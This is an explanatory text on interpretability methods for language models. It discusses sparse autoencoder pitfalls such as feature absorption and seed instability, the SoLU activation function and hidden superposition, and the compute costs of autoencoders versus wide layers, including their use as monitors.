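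The sparsity penalty can also affect which units the autoencoder learns. In the example with three directions, the second and third features add up to (−1, 0). If they often occur together, a fourth unit with the direction (−1, 0) can represent the pair on its own. One unit is then active instead of two, which halves the penalty. Training may therefore create a unit for the combination even if the model never treats it as a separate feature.

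Barez and colleagues describe a related problem called absorption. A unit for words that start with "s" may not activate on "short", because a more specific unit for "short" already includes part of the "starts with s" direction. Someone using the general unit to find such words would miss some for no obvious reason.

An autoencoder's units also depend on its random starting weights. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data with different starting weights, often fewer than half the units match. Common and clear features tend to reappear more consistently than rare ones. This fits with Bricken and colleagues' finding of a close counterpart to the Arabic unit in a second transformer, with a correlation of 0.91. Arabic script is easy to recognise, so this match is little evidence of whether rarer units would reappear.

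One response is to trust only units that appear in several dictionaries, which multiplies the compute needed for training. Another is to adjust the language model itself. Barez and colleagues describe recent work in which researchers trained a model further together with its autoencoder and kept the dictionary's directions close to perpendicular. Each activation then has only one sparse description. But these descriptions apply only to the adjusted model, so its developer would have to use that version.

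A unit's name can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that the "Golden Gate Bridge" unit is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge, so the name fits only its strong activations. Similarly, 98% of tokens are in Arabic script when the Arabic unit is strongly active, compared with 25% when it is barely active. Bricken and colleagues argue, however, that strong activations affect the model's predictions more, so describing those correctly matters most.

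### SoLU and the features it may hide

Changing the activation function adds no weights at all. In an earlier 2022 paper than the one on toy networks, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons clearer with a function they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest numbers. Each neuron's value therefore depends on the others in its layer. The lists (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length as vectors, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on a single neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread over four neurons loses three-quarters of it. This favors putting each feature on its own neuron.

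With SoLU alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The researchers restored the performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU, a step that subtracts the average from the activations and divides them by their standard deviation. With it, SoLU models did as well as ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

Some of the researchers then read text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 blocks, they found a rule for about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons. In the largest model, with 64 blocks and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33% and 42%. They saw only 60 neurons from each model, so the 9-point difference at the largest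 size could easily be chance.

Some of the improvement comes from the added normalisation. A 16-block model with the normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

Normalisation may also undo part of what SoLU does. SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but normalisation then turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same result it would give for the original list. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore regain its strength when no single neuron dominates. Elhage and colleagues suspected that models use this to carry many features in weak activations, where someone who looks only at the strongest examples would miss them.

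The researchers checked one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in names of body parts. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the normalisation. After it, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and covered a single neuron, and the person sorting knew which examples were which. But performance also recovered when they added the normalisation, and together these results suggest that the models benefit from superposition and that training preserves it.

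Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron with one clear meaning when strongly active may have several when weakly active. The chess test of Yang and colleagues supports this doubt, since SoLU scored lower than the ordinary GELU function on both measures. That test counts the positions in which a neuron misses its feature, and raters who see only strong activations can't notice these misses.

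### Paying once or for every token

A layer with a million neurons and an autoencoder with a million units have the same number of weights if they read the same residual stream. Their training compute differs because they process different numbers of tokens. Bricken and colleagues trained their transformer on 100 billion tokens and their autoencoders on 8 billion. At those token counts, training the wide layer would take 12.5 times as much arithmetic as training the autoencoder, or 75 times as much if the autoencoder's program skipped multiplications by zero.

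The wide layer then keeps using more compute for as long as the model is in use. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as running, so training the autoencoder on 8 billion tokens takes as much as running the wide layer on 24 billion. A service that handles a billion tokens a day would match the autoencoder's training compute in 24 days, or in 4 days if the autoencoder's program skipped the zeros.

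Some of the extra compute for a wider layer goes towards better predictions, while a sparse autoencoder leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The model also uses the wide layer's neurons directly, so there is no reconstruction error. However, those neurons may still be polysemantic. The developer also has to choose the layer's width before training, whereas researchers can try several autoencoders on the same model and discard the bad ones.

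If a developer uses an autoencoder to monitor a model in service, it adds compute for every token it checks. Finding the active units out of a million takes 768 million MACs per token, more than five times as many as running the whole of GPT-2. A dictionary of 24,576 units takes only 19 million, about 13% of GPT-2's arithmetic, and Barez and colleagues suggest small dictionaries for this purpose. With a ReLU encoder, each unit's value depends only on its own weights, so monitoring a single known unit takes just 768 MACs per token. But that monitor would miss any case that a more specific unit has absorbed.
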